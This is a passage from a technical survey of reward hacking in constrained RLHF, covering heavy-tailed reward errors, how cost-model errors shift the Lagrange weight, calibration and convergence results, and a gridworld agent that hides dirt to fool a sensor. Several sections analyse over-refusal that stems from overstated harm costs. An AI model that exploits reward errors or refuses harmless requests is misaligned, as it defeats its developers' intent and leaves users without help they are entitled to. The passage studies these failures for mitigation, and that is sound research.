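The formula uses standard deviations and a correlation, which describe typical responses from the reference policy, but strong optimization favours untypical ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that a known correlation or variance under the reference policy places no restriction on actions that this policy never takes. A language model gives nearly every response some probability, but a developer who estimates σ_c from 10,000 samples will probably not see a response that occurs once in a million.

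Such responses matter most if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true values are light-tailed, policies this close to the reference policy are hardly better than it. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

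The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, because those scores all exceed t. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of a score above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the reward error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 200 increases the average error by about 7.5 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.07. With Gaussian errors of the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a KL divergence of 37.5.

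A heavy tail in one model's errors is usually enough to give the combined error a heavy tail. The dangerous cost errors are extreme underestimates, because subtracting a cost that is far too low makes the combined score far too high. Extreme overestimates of cost only make training avoid the response. Changing λ rescales a heavy tail but leaves it heavy, and a positive ρ protects against it only if the errors also cancel on the extreme responses.

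Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly Gaussian, while Starling's were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

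This is good evidence that ordinary reward models do not have the catastrophic kind of error, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests measured the tails of the scores rather than the tails of the errors, and neither model was a cost model. The theorem shows only that harmful low-KL policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce a different policy.

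Real scores are also bounded, so the Gaussian formula is too pessimistic at very small β. If no cost error exceeds ε_c, the average gap between true and learned cost cannot exceed ε_c, whatever λ and β are.

### Errors that depend on true quality

In the Gaussian illustration, training raises the average true combined value r − λc by that value's variance divided by β, so the average keeps rising as β falls, even though the learned score overstates the improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the gold score fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors and true values are not independent, though they do not rule out heavy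 tails that their tests missed.

Even when everything is Gaussian, a correlation between the cost error and true helpfulness adds the term −Cov(e_c, r)/β to the gap between true and learned cost. Suppose the cost model tends to underestimate the harm of truly helpful answers, with a correlation of −0.2, and the standard deviations are 0.5 for the cost error and 2 for true helpfulness. The covariance is then −0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.2, which adds 0.4 points to the gap at β = 0.5.

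Errors can also depend on the true value without being correlated with it. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value V has a standard Gaussian distribution. The error is Gaussian with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every V. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre responses. However strictly one selects for high scores, the average true value levels off instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre responses those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

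Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses dependence through a reward with a spurious component:

r̂ = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that a response is truly acceptable, s is now a feature that raises the learned reward without making the response more acceptable, and α is the share of the reward that reflects q. The learned reward's error, r̂ − q, equals (1 − α)(s − q), so it generally depends on q.

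Gans shows that training multiplies the weight of responses with quality q by two factors, exp(αq/β) and the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among responses of that quality. If s is independent of q, the second factor is the same at every quality and cancels. Training then still favours acceptable responses, but less strongly than it would with a perfect reward. If s is higher or more variable among poor responses, the second factor favours them, and at small β it can outweigh the first.

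In Gans's example, the reference policy has three possible responses and α is 0.6.

| Response | π_ref | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the learned reward looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. But the rare third response has the highest learned reward and the lowest acceptability. Gans proves that average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as β approaches zero. Calculating the values in between shows that it first rises:

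| β | Probability of response 3 | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At moderate β, training mostly shifts probability from response 2 to response 1, which is a true improvement. Once response 2 has almost no probability left, further optimization mainly moves probability from response 1 to response 3. The Gaussian formula predicts an acceptability of 0.84 at β = 0.1, close to the actual 0.82. At β = 0.01 it predicts 1.71, which is impossible for a probability.

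A spurious feature can affect the cost model in the same way, and λ amplifies the effect. If a feature lowers a response's learned cost by δ without making the response less harmful, its relative odds increase by a factor of exp(λδ/β). With δ = 1, λ = 2 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 55, or about 3.8 under the conference version's KL scaling. Nobody knows in general when such features are harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, lists determining when optimizing a learned score remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

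## How errors change the weight on the cost

The formulas for a fixed λ don't determine which value of λ training will reach. Safe RLHF adjusts λ using only the average learned cost, so if λ settles at a positive value, the average ĉ equals τ. If the cost model scores the policy's responses one point too low on average, the true average cost is then τ + 1, but λ doesn't rise to correct this because the average ĉ still equals τ.

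### How far a cost error moves λ

The dual function g(λ) is the highest value that any policy can reach on the Lagrangian at a given λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive a closed form for it, which in terms of costs is

g(λ) = β · average over prompts of log[average of exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) under π_ref] + λτ

The right λ is the one that makes g smallest. Chittepu and colleagues give the first two derivatives:

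g′(λ) = τ − average ĉ under the best policy for λ

g″(λ) = Var(ĉ)/β

Each extra unit of λ lowers the average learned cost by about Var(ĉ)/β, where Var(ĉ) is the variance of the learned cost among the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Variation between prompts doesn't count, because λ can only shift probability among responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the cost model overstates every cost by b. The best policy at each λ stays the same, but the average cost is b higher, so λ has to rise by about

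bβ/Var(ĉ)

With b = 1 and β = 0.1, λ rises by 0.2 if the variance is 0.5 and by about 2 if it is 0.05. The variance is small when the policy answers each prompt in nearly the same way, or when all its answers are about equally harmful.

The formula is a linear approximation. For the locked front door, where β = 1 and the variance at equilibrium is 2.66, it predicts a change of 0.38 per point of error. The exact values are:

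| Cost model | λ at equilibrium | Guide to picking any lock | Refusal | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 0.24 | 68% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Correct | 0.63 | 38% | 7% | 0.0 |
| One point too high | 1.06 | 13% | 19% | −1.0 |

In the conference version of Safe RLHF, which uses a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ), λ is more sensitive to errors. Raising λ increases the weight on the cost but also reduces the weight on the reward, and the change in λ becomes bβ(1 + λ)²/(Var(ĉ) + Cov(r̂, ĉ)). If the learned reward and cost are uncorrelated, this change at λ = 1 is four times as large as it would be with a fixed KL coefficient of β.

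### Errors that a moving λ corrects

Letting λ adjust also corrects some errors. Suppose the reward model overrates harmful responses by a multiple of the learned cost, e_r = aĉ. If λ rises by a, the error cancels and the combined score is r + aĉ − (λ + a)ĉ = r − λĉ. If λ were fixed, the error would remain. For other small reward errors, λ changes by about Cov(ĉ, e_r)/Var(ĉ), which removes the part of the error that varies linearly with the learned cost and leaves the rest.

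λ also corrects the scale of the cost model if τ is zero. When all costs are 1.5 times too large, λ settles at two thirds of its former value and λĉ is unchanged. At a threshold of −3 this no longer works, because an average learned cost of −3 is then a true average of only −2.

Random errors in the cost model make λ too low, even if they average zero under the reference policy. In the Gaussian illustration with β = 0.5, suppose true cost has a standard deviation of 1, the cost error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and helpfulness scores are unrelated to either. If the reference policy's average cost is 5 and τ is 0, the correct λ is 5 × 0.5/1 = 2.5. The error raises the variance of learned cost to 1.25, so training stops at λ = 5 × 0.5/1.25 = 2, where the true average cost is still 1.0. A fifth of the apparent reduction in cost is error, as it is at a fixed weight.

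### Bounds for scores learned from limited data

Latham and Moharrami prove how much harm errors in both scores can do when λ is chosen by minimizing the learned dual function. Their constraint is a minimum average score, while Safe RLHF's is a maximum average cost, but the results carry over with the sign reversed. As in their bound on the learned weights, they assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the true values are weighted sums of known features, and that the comparisons vary along every feature. The results for λ also assume that the set of responses is finite, that the reference policy gives each response a positive probability, and that some policy beats the required minimum by a positive margin, called the slack.

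Finally, the developer must be able to compute the best policy and its average scores exactly. This is realistic for a short list of candidate responses, but Latham and Moharrami call it a substantial assumption for free text generation.

With high probability, no reward error exceeds ε_r and no cost error exceeds ε_c. The learned slope g′ can be wrong by ε_c plus a second term, which arises because wrong scores also produce a different policy. This term is proportional to 1/β, so at small β the learned λ could be far from the correct one. Whatever λ is, though, the learned policy's true average cost, which measures its safety, differs from its learned average cost by at most ε_c.

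Their first theorem limits how large the correct λ can be. If a safe policy scores D points lower on the KL-penalized reward than the best unconstrained policy and beats the limit by a slack of s, then

λ ≤ D/s

If a safe policy gives up 5 points and has a slack of 1, λ is capped at 5. If its slack is only 0.1, the cap is 50. The algorithm uses a version of this cap computed from learned scores, R.

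The second theorem is about a search that starts at λ = 0 and takes T steps down the slope of the learned dual function. The final policy exceeds the true limit by at most

ε_c + L·R/(T + 1)

where L is an upper bound on g″. Compared with the best policy that truly meets the limit, it loses at most

min{2ε_r, ε_r²/(2β)} + R·ε_c

The first term, which comes from the reward error, is the same as at a fixed λ. With ε_r = ε_c = 0.1, β = 0.5 and R = 5, the reward error contributes 0.01 and the cost error 0.5. A cost error moves the limit, and λ measures how much the best achievable objective changes per point of movement. A hundred times as many comparisons would divide the reward term by about 100 but the cost term by about 10. If these worst-case bounds are a guide, extra labels are more useful for the cost model than for the reward model when λ is large.

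The loss can also be negative, since a policy that breaks the limit may score higher than the best one that respects it.

### Tightening the limit to allow for cost errors

The bound on cost still allows the policy to exceed the limit τ by up to ε_c. Latham and Moharrami's conservative variant removes this violation by requiring the average learned cost to stay below τ − ε_c. The procedure first tests λ = 0 and returns that policy if it meets the tighter limit. Otherwise it checks the policy that always gives the response with the lowest learned cost. If that policy's average learned cost is not below the tighter limit, the procedure stops and reports that it has certified no policy. If it is below, the procedure computes R and bisects the interval from 0 to R, keeping the upper end at a λ that meets the tighter limit, and returns the upper end.

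The third theorem guarantees that the returned policy meets the true limit whenever the error bounds hold. But the possible loss is larger, because the cost term doubles to 2Rε_c and R increases. In the example above, the slack shrinks from 1 to 0.9, R increases from 5 to 5.6, and the bound on the loss rises from 0.51 to about 1.12, plus a search error that halves with every step.

A true slack above 2ε_c ensures that the procedure finds a policy. With less, it may stop even though a safe policy exists. For example, if the safest policy has a true cost 0.15 below the limit and ε_c is 0.1, its learned slack could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, but the procedure needs it to be above 0.1.

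The usefulness of the conservative variant depends on the size of ε_c, and the proven value can be very large. The factor 1/γ in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible score B. Latham and Moharrami fitted linear scores to about 74,000 examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the largest fitted weight vector had a length of about 116. Using that length for B makes 1/γ larger than 10^100. ε_c then equals its trivial maximum of 2B, so the conservative variant could certify a policy only for a limit that every response already meets.

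The experiment therefore tests the search for λ, not the guarantee. It reverses the roles in Safe RLHF, making safety the target and helpfulness the constraint. Each prompt had two candidate responses, and the reference policy chose between them according to their length-adjusted likelihood under Alpaca-7B. The constraint was to close 70% of the gap in learned helpfulness between the reference policy and one that always picks the more helpful response.

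| Learned score | Reference policy, training data | Learned policy, training data | Learned policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | −1.90 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Helpfulness (required: −0.6473) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

The learned policy missed the helpfulness requirement by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data. Every number in the table is a score from a learned model, and the requirement is also based on the learned helpfulness model's scores. The run used a hand-tuned step size and the average λ over 1,000 steps, which the theorems don't cover.

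A second experiment used artificial data with 100 prompts and 10 responses to each, for which the true values were known. As the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, both the constraint violation and the loss of reward approached zero. This supports the theory where its assumptions hold. Neither experiment included the conservative variant.

### Finding λ on a calibration set

Chittepu and colleagues use the dual function to find λ without training the policy. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), samples 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the reference policy and scores them once with the reward and cost models. For any trial value of λ, reweighting these responses by exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) gives an estimate of the average cost the best policy would have. Binary search then finds the λ at which that average equals τ. To answer a new prompt, LARA samples 20 responses from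 the reference policy and returns the one with the highest r̂ − λĉ (best-of-N sampling).

Their theorem shows that the estimated λ is within ε/μ of the correct value with high probability. The numerator ε shrinks as the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, K, increase. The denominator μ is the smallest value of g″ in the search range, so low variance in cost again makes λ hard to estimate accurately.

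The theorem's constants are very pessimistic. If scores and λ are at most 1 and β is 1, costs span only two points, yet the term for the number of responses is about 1,545/√K, or about 345 when K = 20. The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but a developer cannot use it to determine how accurate λ is after 40,000 responses.

The team resampled the calibration set 10,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of λ to guard against a mismatch between calibration prompts and real ones. This accounts for sampling uncertainty but not for errors in the cost model, which shift all 10,000 values together.

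A test with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, shows how sensitive λ can be. The team lowered the threshold in steps and recorded λ and the average learned cost. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| τ | λ | Average learned cost | Fall in cost per unit of λ since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 | |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 0.72 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.23 |
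| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 | 0.009 |
| −5.00 | no solution | | |

Overstating every cost by a quarter point has the same effect on λ as lowering the threshold by that amount. At τ = −3.75, such an error would raise λ by about 0.3. At τ = −4.25, it would raise λ from 1.7 to 17, and the policy would then choose almost entirely by the learned cost, including its errors. An overstatement of three quarters of a point would leave no solution. In Safe RLHF, λ would then keep rising or stay at its cap, so a λ stuck at the cap may mean that the policy is harmful or that the cost model's zero point is wrong.

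LARA worked as intended when measured by the learned scores. With both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, values of λ smaller than LARA's broke the limit, and larger ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. When separate reward and cost models graded the responses to 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the language model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF, which retrains it.

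When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, however, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated λ and a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the grading models, so it may have been rating overall quality both times. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if much of the fall in learned cost were error. The grading models come from the Safe RLHF project, several of whose members also built the dataset used to train LARA's own models, so the two sets of models may share some mistakes. The paper doesn't include human ratings, which could settle the question.

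Calibrating λ in advance also assumes that the final policy matches the one in the formula. Chittepu and colleagues warn that choosing from fewer responses than the calibration used would make λ too aggressive. Huang and colleagues instead find λ first, then train the model once with it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that a neural network trained this way may never reach the ideal policy.

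### Lag and noise during training

Primal-dual methods update λ and the policy together, so they can respond to the policy that training actually produces, but the lag in λ can make them oscillate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy breaks the limit if λ changes too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ changes too aggressively. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting instability a widely recognized problem even with only one multiplier.

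Noise in the estimated average cost also causes errors in λ. Safe RLHF's update rule amplifies this noise when λ is high, because each change in ln λ is proportional to λ. With a step size of 0.04, an estimate that is one point too high makes the next λ 4% too high when λ is 1, and 49% too high when λ is 10.

Stooke and colleagues reduce oscillation by adding two terms to the usual running total of violations. A proportional term responds to the current violation, and a derivative term responds when cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. They keep the running total because only it removes a persistent violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes this controller to also estimate outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulated environments. All of these controllers steer the measured cost to the limit, so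 if the measurement is biased, the true cost settles above or below the limit even when oscillation is reduced.

How an algorithm normalizes scores can also change the effect of λ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a developer combines reward and cost before this step, the standard deviation depends on λ. Raising λ then also changes the strength of the reward, by a different amount for each prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes reward and cost separately before combining them. This kept λ steadier and met the limits more reliably in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

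Their costs recorded whether a rule was broken. With a learned cost, normalizing the reward and cost separately could magnify errors. If the responses to one prompt are all equally harmful, any differences in their learned costs come entirely from model error. If those costs have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes the differences ten times larger.

### What the convergence proofs cover

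Li and colleagues explain why plain primal-dual training can circle around the solution instead of reaching it. In the simplest case, one player changes x to raise the product xy, while the other changes y to lower it. With a step size of α, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so x and y spiral outwards. The average over all steps can still approach the solution, but developers normally deploy the last model.

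Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, updates λ with 2v_t − v_{t−1} instead of the latest violation, v_t. If the violation has fallen from 2 points to 1.5, the update uses 1, as if the violation would fall by the same amount again. Over many steps, these updates add up to the running total of violations plus the current one, so their effect on λ closely resembles that of the proportional term used by Stooke and colleagues.

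Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last λ converge to the solution at a geometric rate if training can set the probability of every response directly. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response, which is tiny for long responses.

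In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the optimistic method met the safety constraint, while plain updates ended with worse safety scores. They chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. Their step size for λ was 0.5, compared with the 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that Safe RLHF is unstable at its usual settings. The models that provided the training scores also graded the results. Neither the proofs nor the experiment addresses errors in those models, because training converges to the solution for the learned scores.

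Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, measure the policy's cost from human labels instead of the learned cost. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each of K rounds, their algorithm trains a policy for the current λ and samples responses from it. Several people then label each response safe or unsafe. If a share q of them call it unsafe, its estimated cost is again ln(q/(1 − q)), and the algorithm uses the average of these estimates to update λ. An error in the learned cost can still distort the policy, but it no longer distorts the measurement of the policy's cost used to update λ.

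Du and colleagues prove that, over K rounds of training, both the violation and the loss of reward shrink like 1/√K, apart from errors due to the limited number of labels and to comparisons that cover the policy's responses poorly. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the K rounds, so a single round's policy may violate the limit by more. The method also needs either many labels per response or a floor on the estimated cost. For a response with a cost of −3, ten labels would contain no "unsafe" verdict about 60% of the time, and the formula would then give a cost of minus infinity.

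In their experiments, Du and colleagues set λ without fresh human labels because such labels are expensive. One version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained at λ = 2 and updated λ with a learned cost model from the Safe RLHF project. After less than an hour of training, it scored better than its starting point on another reward model and cost model from the same project.

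## Which responses optimization exploits

Variances and correlations determine how much error training can pick up, but what the resulting answers look like depends on which responses the reward and cost models get wrong, and in which direction.

### Two meanings of disagreement

A response can score well on reward and badly on cost without either model being wrong, because the reward model measures usefulness and the cost model measures risk. In the example of the locked front door, the full guide to picking any lock is useful but risky, so it has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. The weight λ sets how much the cost counts relative to the reward.

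The members of an ensemble, by contrast, all estimate the same quantity. If two reward models on a common scale score a response 3 and 1, at least one of them is off by a point or more, whatever the true value is. Agreement proves less, because the models may make the same mistake.

If the reward model overestimates a response's helpfulness and the cost model underestimates its harm, the response looks both helpful and harmless. The two scores don't conflict in this case, so conflict between them is a poor warning of error.

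### The four combinations of errors

The table shows what happens to a response when its reward score is too high or too low by 0.6 points and its cost score is too high or too low by 0.5 points. The last column gives the factor by which the errors multiply the response's relative odds at λ = 2 and β = 0.5.

| Reward | Cost | Combined error at λ = 1 | Combined error at λ = 2 | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
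| Too high | Too low | +1.1 | +1.6 | × 25 |
| Too high | Too high | +0.1 | −0.4 | × 0.45 |
| Too low | Too low | −0.1 | +0.4 | × 2.2 |
| Too low | Too high | −1.1 | −1.6 | × 0.04 |

Errors raise a response's combined score at every positive λ only when its reward is overestimated and its cost is underestimated. If the four combinations of over- and underestimated reward and cost are equally common among otherwise equal responses, responses with this combination make up 90% of the policy's output after training at λ = 2.

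When both scores err in the same direction, the sign of the net error depends on λ. Here it changes at λ = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Above that value, underestimating both a response's helpfulness and its harm raises its combined score.

The policy almost stops producing the responses in the last row, so their errors are hard to notice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry for a single reward model. Policies exploit overestimates, but an overly pessimistic reward model underestimates good policies, so training excludes them.

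### How overstated cost leads to refusals

Suppose a user asks a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A correct answer has a true reward of 2, a refusal has a true reward of −1, and both have a true cost of −3. At λ = 1, the answer's combined score is 5 and the refusal's is 2. If the cost model instead gives the answer a cost of 1 because of the word "kill", the answer's combined score drops to 1, below the refusal's. With this error, the refusal scores higher at any λ above 0.75.

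Both of the refusal's scores are correct. The error is in the scoring of an answer that the policy now rarely gives, so an audit that looked for inflated scores among the policy's own responses would miss it.

Early chat models refused questions like this one. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert gives examples from Llama 2's time and from Claude 2.1, but warns against blaming the training method alone, because the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt (standing instructions given to a deployed model) also affect refusals. Lambert adds that these refusals have become less prominent over time.

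Overstated costs on harmless answers also raise λ, which makes refusals more attractive on other prompts as well.

A policy that refuses too much can still give harmful answers and meet a limit on average cost, because its very safe responses offset the harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation. In its experiments, a policy that already met the limit did not become safer with further training under it, and still often gave unsafe responses.

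### Evidence that a cost model overstates harm

The most direct evidence comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy. The cost model rated only 94 safe. The team's own cost model rated 786 safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have flagged at least 620 safe responses as unsafe. The experts' ratings imply that at least 588 of these were also helpful.

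The team also used XSTest, a public test set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human raters found that the Safe RLHF policy correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. Using the cost model instead of human raters gave counts of 18 and 14.

The cost model therefore seems to have flagged refusals as well as answers. In one published example, a refusal that called the request dangerous and unethical got a positive cost. If the model overstates the cost of every response to a prompt by the same amount, refusals gain no advantage at a given λ, which may explain how the policy still answered 88% of the harmless prompts properly.

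Pandit and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose cost models classified about 85% of test responses correctly in the later rounds. Dai and colleagues also trained the policy toward an average cost of −3, so most of its responses should have had negative costs on prompts like those in training. Pandit and colleagues drew their 1,000 prompts from their own collection, which includes many attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, and they had trained their rival model on similar material. The size of the gap may be specific to those prompts.

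Pandit and colleagues offer two explanations. The cost model may react to alarming words instead of meaning, which fits their examples. Training on comparisons may also push a safe response's cost above zero, because the model has to rank safe responses against each other. These comparisons could outweigh the safety labels, since k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels.

The second explanation doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which each comparison comes with the labels of both responses. If the safe response with the highest cost had a cost of zero or more, each comparison with another safe response would push that cost up with a slope of at most 1/2, while the accompanying label would push it down with a slope of at least 1/2. Comparisons with unsafe responses would also push it down. So if every cost could adjust freely and the labels were consistent,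 this cost would end up below zero. Misleading features and unfamiliar prompts are more likely causes.

### Refusals, evasions and disclaimers in trained models

Llama 2 was trained with separate safety and helpfulness models, and its false refusals increased when Meta's researchers added safety data. *Llama 2* reports a false-refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary prompts with all the safety data, but a much higher rate on harmless prompts chosen to be borderline. The average helpfulness score stayed constant throughout, so an average reward can hide refusals concentrated on a small group of prompts. The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the weight between the two scores, so it doesn't measure the effect of λ.

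Other symptoms appeared when Anthropic trained models on an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added the same stock reassurances to their answers to most red-team prompts. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), compared a model whose preference data included helpfulness comparisons with one whose data did not. Only the model without them became evasive, after seeming to perform best around step 250 of training. The paper suggests that the missing helpfulness data was the main cause. In a method with two scores, a very large λ would have a similar effect, because helpfulness would have almost no influence on training.

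*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists overly cautious and overly verbose responses as examples of reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a learned reward.

Over-refusal also occurs without a learned cost. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful political prompts. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models trained on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals rejected more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. According to the paper, this happens because each training step on a toxic prompt also makes the model more likely to refuse prompts it processes similarly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, cites further evidence that such failures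 often come from overgeneralizing from wording or topic.

These results make it hard to identify the cause of a refusal. A policy trained on r̂ − λĉ might refuse a harmless request because the cost model assigns too high a cost to answering, because λ is too high, or because the policy has generalized refusals from similar prompts. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the learned costs of the answer and the refusal with human judgements of both.

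### From one learned score to two

Gao and colleagues originated the gold-model experiments that most measurements of overoptimization now follow. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

d(a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy and acted only like stopping early.

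They think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. They had seen such answers in other experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. Smaller policies relied more on response length, but correcting for length did not stop overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that increases by only 40% over this range. These experiments all had a single objective.

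In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied two scores together. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. The METEOR score measured how closely the wording of the generated line matched the original line, with credit for synonyms. The intent score was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines to the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise. They replaced human judgement with an average of six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the original wording and three for variety and length.

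The team first trained policies on each score alone, with five runs per score and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, which gave each score its own stopping point. They then fitted a surface to the results of all the runs, with the two scores as coordinates and the evaluation score as height. The peak of this surface marked the best joint stopping point, which differed from the two separate ones.

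Next they used the stopping points as thresholds. The most successful method kept the policy close to the reference policy while holding each score at its threshold. Its weights could become negative, so training pushed a score back down if it rose above its threshold. This method beat PPO with fixed weights chosen after ten trial runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long.

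The thresholds had to be fairly precise. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed both scores past the useful range, and the evaluation score was again lower. The joint stopping point also worked better than the two separate ones.

Safe RLHF sets a threshold for the cost but not for the reward, so only the KL penalty and the developers' choice of checkpoint limit overoptimization of the reward. The cost threshold is meant to keep the policy safe, and it may not match the point at which the cost model stops being useful.

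The experiment shows that testing two scores separately can give the wrong stopping points for training on both. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift in the joint stopping point to correlation between the two scores, but they didn't vary the correlation, so the experiment can't confirm the cause. They also chose the evaluation score's metrics so that overoptimization would occur, which partly explains its rise and fall. Neither of the two scores measured harm, and the evaluation score is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

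### A cost aimed at known exploits

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a handwritten cost that penalizes known exploits. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The robot earns reward for every cell where a sensor detects no dirt, but the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

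An agent trained on the sensor's reward covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted a cost, with a fixed weight of 2, for each covered cell and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, and its final sensor score was also 23.

Osei made other changes besides the cost. Delivery takes several steps that random exploration rarely finds, so Osei supplied 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, and half of every training batch came from them. The new agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. All training used a single layout.

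Osei proves that in this environment

sensor reward = true reward + cost

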